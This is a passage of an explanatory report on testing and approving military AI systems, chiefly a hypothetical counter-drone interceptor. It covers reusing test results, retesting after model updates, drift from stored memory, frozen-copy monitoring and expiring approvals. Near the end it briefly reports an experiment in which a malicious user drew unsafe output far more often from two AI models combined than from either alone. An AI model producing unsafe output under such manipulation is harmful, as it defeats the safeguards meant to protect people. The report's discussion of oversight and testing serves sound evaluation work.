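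Developers can improve this evidence with fairly little effort. If a unit numbers every launch before take-off, drones that vanish are still counted. If each crew alternates between both models, differences in skill mostly cancel out. A fault that keeps recurring is worth fixing even without good statistics. But results from small drones over trenches will be of little use for predicting how a jet such as the FQ-44A will perform, because it may have to fight at long range and over water, against different sensors and weapons.

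### Reusing results and approving weapons for now

The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum with the ten-day limit for legal reviews, which Hegseth first signed on 28 September 2026, also requires officials to use one another's test results. If another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a component, a configuration or a test result, officials must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government business. They may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

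Reusing test results avoids a lot of pointless work. If the Army has shown that the interceptor's battery doesn't catch fire in storage, the Air Force learns nothing by repeating the test. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should make results from different services easier to compare.

It can be hard to decide whether the new use is the same as the one tested. Suppose the Army tested the interceptor at a desert base with almost no air traffic, and an air base near a city wants it for the same type of drone. The city has fog, radio noise from phone masts and police helicopters overhead. The battery results carry over to the new base, but the results on telling drones from helicopters probably don't. An official could accept the battery results and ask for a short trial of whether the interceptor can tell drones from helicopters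 near the city.

The memorandum also introduces interim approvals. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue a conditional or time-limited approval so that operators can use the system while others finish the paperwork. This could work like the task-based certification described earlier. The city base might get the interceptor for 90 days, in daylight only, on condition that it logs every launch. Officials would then need to check the log before renewing the approval, so that the temporary permission doesn't become permanent without anyone looking at the evidence.

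Hegseth wants officials to count delay as a risk. Vincent writes that they must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, and that a rejected request needs a signed explanation. An official who hasn't answered after 30 days can expect the requester to tell the Secretary's office. Neither account mentions a matching duty to explain an approval. If there is none, an unsure official has a personal reason to approve. Requiring a short written reason for both decisions would remove that bias and take little time.

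The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons. Under the memorandum, buying, testing or delivering a system counts as a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 presumably still apply to any of these weapons that are autonomous.

### When does delay cost more lives than haste?

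People at a base waiting for interceptors can die if delivery is delayed, but a poorly tested weapon may kill the people it is supposed to protect. Even weapons that have been in service for years can do this. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen.

Which risk is greater depends on numbers that officials can at least try to estimate. Suppose drone attacks kill two people a month at a base and the interceptors would halve that, so each month of delay leads to one more death. Suppose also that the interceptors would fly 100 times a month and that five people would die each time one attacked a friendly helicopter by mistake. The interceptors would then save more people than they killed if they made that mistake on fewer than one flight in 500. At one flight in 1,000, they would kill an average of one person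 every two months while saving two, and at one in 200 they would kill five in that time while still saving only two.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 500, testers would need about 1,500 flights without such an attack. At 20 flights a day, that takes 75 days, in which the drones would kill two or three more people. If the interceptor is safe, fielding it sooner could prevent some of those deaths, but if it is unsafe, fielding it sooner could kill more people than the delay would. Officials can often field it early with much less risk by allowing launches only in airspace closed to friendly aircraft.

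The argument for fielding systems before testing ends is weaker at bases inside the United States. Recent drone incursions there have mainly raised fears of surveillance, and an interceptor that picks the wrong target may hit a civilian aircraft.

The case for starting production early is weaker still for the CCA, because nobody is dying for lack of one today. The Air Force can answer that a war might start before a slower programme delivers anything. GAO's 2026 assessment partly supports this, since major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. But GAO also found that starting early doesn't reliably save time. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes had immature technology when they entered a fast-track route meant to take five years at most, and this delayed some of them. The Air Force could keep most of the benefit of its early start by building only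 enough aircraft for training and tests, then placing larger orders after the chosen software has flown in them against pilots who are trying to win.

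## How long does a test result hold once the system changes?

Even if the Air Force waits for the CCA's chosen software to pass its trials before placing large orders, the results will apply to one software version on one aircraft against the opponents it faced at the time. Each result holds until something that affected it changes, so how long it lasts depends on what it measured. A measurement of the interceptor's wing strength may hold for years, while its success rate against jamming may be out of date in a month.

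### What makes a result stale

Software updates are the most common change. After an ordinary edit, an engineer can compare the old and new code line by line, but retraining may change millions of numbers at once. New hardware can change how the same software behaves. If the interceptor gets a sharper camera, a distant drone that used to cover 20 pixels might cover 40, a size that was rare in the detector's training pictures.

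An enemy can make a test result out of date without any change to the weapon, as Russia did when it adapted its jamming to the Excalibur shell. Users can also do so by changing the mission. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could judge for themselves whether the new technique worked, but testers will probably have to make that judgment for an autonomous weapon.

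Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so a test result describes them only as they were when tested. In the Department's example, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could make it avoid harmless brown ground too. Such a system may also forget how to handle important situations because it rarely encounters them. The Department says this kind of learning is not yet widespread.

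Stored memory can change how a system behaves even if its model stays the same. Suppose the interceptor records where it has seen gulls to waste less time on them. After three months beside a rubbish tip, it might ignore everything above the tip, including an attacking drone.

### Deciding what to repeat

Repeating every test after every change would take too long, so engineers use change-impact analysis to choose which tests to repeat. They list what changed, trace which other parts use its output or share its computer, and look for earlier results that relied on any of those parts.

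System-theoretic process analysis, a hazard-analysis method, could help engineers trace what a change affects. Engineers draw a diagram of which parts control which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed, or if it lasted too long. The Department describes a team that did this before flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. After an update, engineers could start from the changed part of such a diagram and follow the arrows.

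Regression tests are tests that an earlier version passed, which engineers rerun to check that nothing has broken. Many use a fixed reference set of recordings or scenarios, so testers can compare versions case by case. If the old and new versions of a detector each find 950 of 1,000 recorded drones, the new one may have found 30 that the old one missed and missed 30 that the old one found. If those 30 new misses are all the same type of drone, the enemy can use that type to get past the new version, even though the overall score is unchanged.

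The Department recommends updating test data regularly to reflect new conditions and threats, which conflicts with keeping a set fixed. Testers can keep both a fixed set and an updated one. If the same software still scores 95 percent on the fixed set but its monthly score on new recordings falls from 90 to 80 percent, the enemy or the conditions have probably changed.

Isolating critical code, such as flight control, reduces retesting. The Department recommends separate development environments for critical and other software, which cost more at the start and need a modular design. Isolation can stop a fault in one part from corrupting another part's code, but the faulty part can still send the other bad instructions.

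### A new recognition model for the interceptor

Suppose developers give the interceptor a new target-recognition model and leave the flight-control software exactly as it was. The planner, which decides when to attack, is also unchanged. It orders an attack when the model is at least 90 percent sure that an object is an enemy drone, and otherwise takes a second look. Testers run both models on a reference set of 1,000 recorded attack drones and 1,000 recorded friendly helicopters, with these imaginary results:

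| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Drones attacked | 930 | 970 |
| Helicopters attacked | 2 | 12 |
| Correct decisions overall | 96.4% | 97.9% |

The new model makes fewer mistakes overall, but it makes the interceptor six times as likely to attack a helicopter. The new model may give higher confidence scores in general, so more of its answers reach the 90 percent mark, whether they are right or wrong. The developers could raise the mark to 95 percent, but testers would then have to check that setting on recordings nobody had used to choose it.

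The new model can also affect how the interceptor flies. If it takes 0.12 seconds to process an image instead of 0.08, and the two aircraft are closing at 100 metres per second, the interceptor's distance reading is out of date by another four metres. If the model also switches more often between two nearby drones, the planner will order sharp reversals that the old model rarely caused. The flight-control software may never have received such commands in its tests. Engineers can check this by logging the new commands in simulation and comparing them with the ones they tested.

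| Earlier result | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Battery and airframe tests | Keep | The model doesn't affect them |
| Flight-control tests | Keep if the commands stay within the tested range | The code is the same, but its inputs may not be |
| Safety monitor's recoveries | Keep for the dives already tested, and test any new kind | The agent may now dive differently |
| Timing on the flight computer | Repeat | The new model may run more slowly |
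| Encounters with friendly aircraft | Repeat | The decision to attack depends on the model |
| Trials against drone pilots | Retry the old tricks, then let the pilots look for new ones | Old weaknesses may return and new ones may appear |

Repeating the 299 staged encounters with friendly aircraft would be expensive, but testers can first run the new model on the recordings from those flights. If it leads to the same decisions at the same moments in 280 encounters, those results should still hold. In the other 19, the replay is informative only until the two models disagree. After that, an interceptor using the new model would have flown somewhere else and captured different images, so testers have to simulate those encounters or fly them again. The replay provides little evidence if the developers trained the new model on the same recordings.

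### Changes that nobody declares

Change-impact analysis starts from a list of changes, so it misses any that nobody has recorded, such as the interceptor's growing memory of gulls. Post-acceptance testing, which continues after a system enters service, can catch some of these. The Department recommends collecting data from everyday use and regularly testing the system in realistic and difficult scenarios. This testing takes staff and money for as long as the system is in use, and it can disrupt operations.

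A monitor can miss a slow decline if it compares each week only with the week before. If an interceptor's hit rate falls by one percentage point a week and the alarm sounds only after a five-point drop in one week, it will stay silent even after 20 weeks, when the rate is 20 points lower.

Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the system as officials approved it, including its starting memory. Testers regularly run a sample of real mission inputs through this copy and compare its behaviour with that of the system in service. They first need to know how much two identical copies differ by chance. Suppose two runs of the frozen interceptor typically disagree on 4 of 200 recorded sightings, but the interceptor in service disagrees with the frozen copy on 14. The memory of the interceptor in service has probably changed its behaviour. Testers can then remove stored items a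 few at a time until the difference disappears, which might let them trace it to the rubbish tip.

### The study of agentic systems

This comparison is one of many methods in the August 2026 study by Richard and colleagues on how much confidence testing can justify in AI agents for military command and control. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices by asking what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They then examined how seven properties of agentic systems, such as memory that lasts between sessions, weaken each assumption.

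They also worked out ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

| Subject | What existing tests assume | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample them; they can specify the inputs; the connected tools and systems are known before deployment | The agent is trusted only for a stated role and setting; testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen |
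| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process; results stay valid until a declared change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a real change from random variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified; corrections reach everything that depends on them in time |
| Combination | A component's test results are still a good guide once it is part of a larger system | Testers establish confidence again for the whole system; they can observe what agents pass to each other; they can trace failures to their source; they can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge from the combination |
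| Supervision | An operator understands the system well enough, and has the time and authority, to stop it | None, because the study does not assess this assumption |

The most important assumption here is that test results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. In the study's example, an AI system maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group, and each new watch officer inherits it. The system passes on its own inferences along with the original observations, without marking which are which. These inferences affect its later behaviour, but they were not there when testers examined it. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a retest under current practice. Freezing the memory would solve this problem, but the system could then no longer carry information from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

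Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two AI models as evidence for the claims about combined systems. A malicious user got unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone, but 43 percent of the time with the two together. So recertifying one agent provides poor evidence about a team that includes it.

The study has considerable limits. Richard and colleagues tested no systems and inferred the weaknesses from published descriptions. They held about a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with participants chosen through personal relationships, so the interviews can illustrate a practice but not show how common it is. Classified programmes and informal habits on test ranges may already address some of the gaps, and the study largely omits the practices of countries such as China. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them for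 command and control.

The argument about memory is convincing even without an experiment, because a version number can't record changes outside the versioned software. But the study can't show how often such changes make a military system worse, or by how much.

### Approvals that expire

Richard and colleagues propose that where testers can't produce the evidence, officials should manage the remaining uncertainty by setting conditions under which an approval expires and making someone responsible for it. Officials would then keep renewing the decision to field a system.

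The interceptor's approval might lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the developers retrain the model, a new type of attacking drone appears, or the interceptor's results differ from its frozen copy's on more than 5 percent of sightings. A named officer would watch for these events, since otherwise everyone involved might assume that someone else was reading the logs. The officer would need the authority to restrict the interceptor and the money to retest it.

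An expiry date alone is a crude limit on how long a test result holds. If the enemy makes an important change every six weeks on average, at random times, there is a 49 percent chance that nothing important has changed after 30 days, but only a 12 percent chance after 90. The three-year limit in the Coons–Reed bill would cover 36 versions of a system with monthly updates. Limits tied to events are better, but somebody has to decide how large a change in behaviour should lead to a retest, a return to the old version or withdrawal from service. Richard and colleagues list this as one of the main unresolved problems.

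American civil aviation already works much like this. The owner of a private aircraft normally can't fly it unless an authorised mechanic has inspected it within the past 12 months. After an alteration that may have noticeably changed how it flies, a pilot has to test it in the air before it carries passengers. If a dangerous fault turns up in other aircraft of the same design, the regulator can order every owner to fix it. The owner or operator is primarily responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy.

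The comparison with aircraft inspections has limits, because mechanics know from long experience where metal cracks and how quickly, while nobody has similar knowledge of how learned models fail. A military system also has enemies looking for ways to defeat it after it passes a test. Grounding a private aircraft is mostly an inconvenience, but an air base that switches off its interceptors may have no other defence. It would make more sense to restrict a military system whose approval has expired to a narrower use, such as launches only in airspace closed to friendly aircraft.

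### Update often or freeze the software?

The case for frequent updates is that an enemy who adapts in weeks can make a weapon useless if its software stays the same. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, note that the US Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis warships at sea in 2024. They think weapons will need changes within hours, days or weeks. Leaving the software unchanged also gives the enemy more time to study it, and any trick that works against it will keep working.

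The case for freezing a system is that testers can gather much more evidence about a version that stays the same, and troops can learn how it behaves. Schmidt and colleagues, two of whom (Schmidt and Guertin) have directed DOT&E, accept part of this argument. They warn that updates can introduce new bugs, and they cite a 2024 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found that the gap between fielding and testing is widening.

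Small risks add up when updates are frequent. If each monthly update has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). If regression tests catch four out of five such faults, the chance that at least one gets through is about 11 percent. That may be acceptable if the fault makes the system miss a drone, but probably not if it makes the system attack a helicopter.

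Even a frozen version can't be fully tested, so developers have to choose which parts to freeze. The interceptor's safety monitor and arming logic have little need to change when the enemy changes. The recognition model does have to change, and the example above shows that a better model can be more dangerous to friendly aircraft. Developers could therefore add a separate, frozen check that blocks an attack on anything sending a friendly identification signal, however the model classifies it. They could also give each update to a few interceptors first and keep the old version ready.

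### What is known about current retesting

There seem to be no published figures on how often American programmes retest after an update, or how many faults the retests find. Most of the evidence is about rules. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and checked the official instructions for staff at each step. The core guidance gave little or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace it or how to manage a decline in its performance. Other documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices had to work out for themselves how to apply them. The study did not examine real programmes, some of which may do better than the documents require.

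Richard and colleagues found that regression testing follows declared software releases, and that monitoring of a system's input data is better developed than monitoring of its behaviour.

Automation can greatly shorten security approval. *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026) describes a US Army contact-tracing app that spent six months in security review in 2021 because of a one-line change. The Army has since built automated checks that take about five minutes, and the average approval time has fallen from seven months to two hours. But these checks cover cybersecurity, and it is much harder to automate testing whether a weapon still works against a new kind of jamming.

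The Pentagon now wants to bring operational testing closer to this model. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It applies to software throughout its life, but exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. DOT&E must require testers to connect operational evaluations to the automated pipelines that build, test and release new versions. Testers must also plan early, observe development and accept validated automated results, performance data and data from systems in use as "test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity".

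That phrase could mean that testers should accept such evidence only when it is realistic enough, or that validated results automatically count as realistic enough. The first reading would save time without lowering the standard, but the second could let a programme replace flight tests with simulator scores. Under either reading, DOT&E has reason to welcome automated evidence, because its staff of 46 can't examine every weekly release in detail.

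The instruction should also make it easier to identify what changed. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Testers could use these records to check whether a model had trained on their reference recordings. They would still have to decide what the pipeline measures. If it reported only overall accuracy, the interceptor's new recognition model would pass as an improvement, from 96.4 to 97.9 percent, and testers would not learn of its problem with helicopters.
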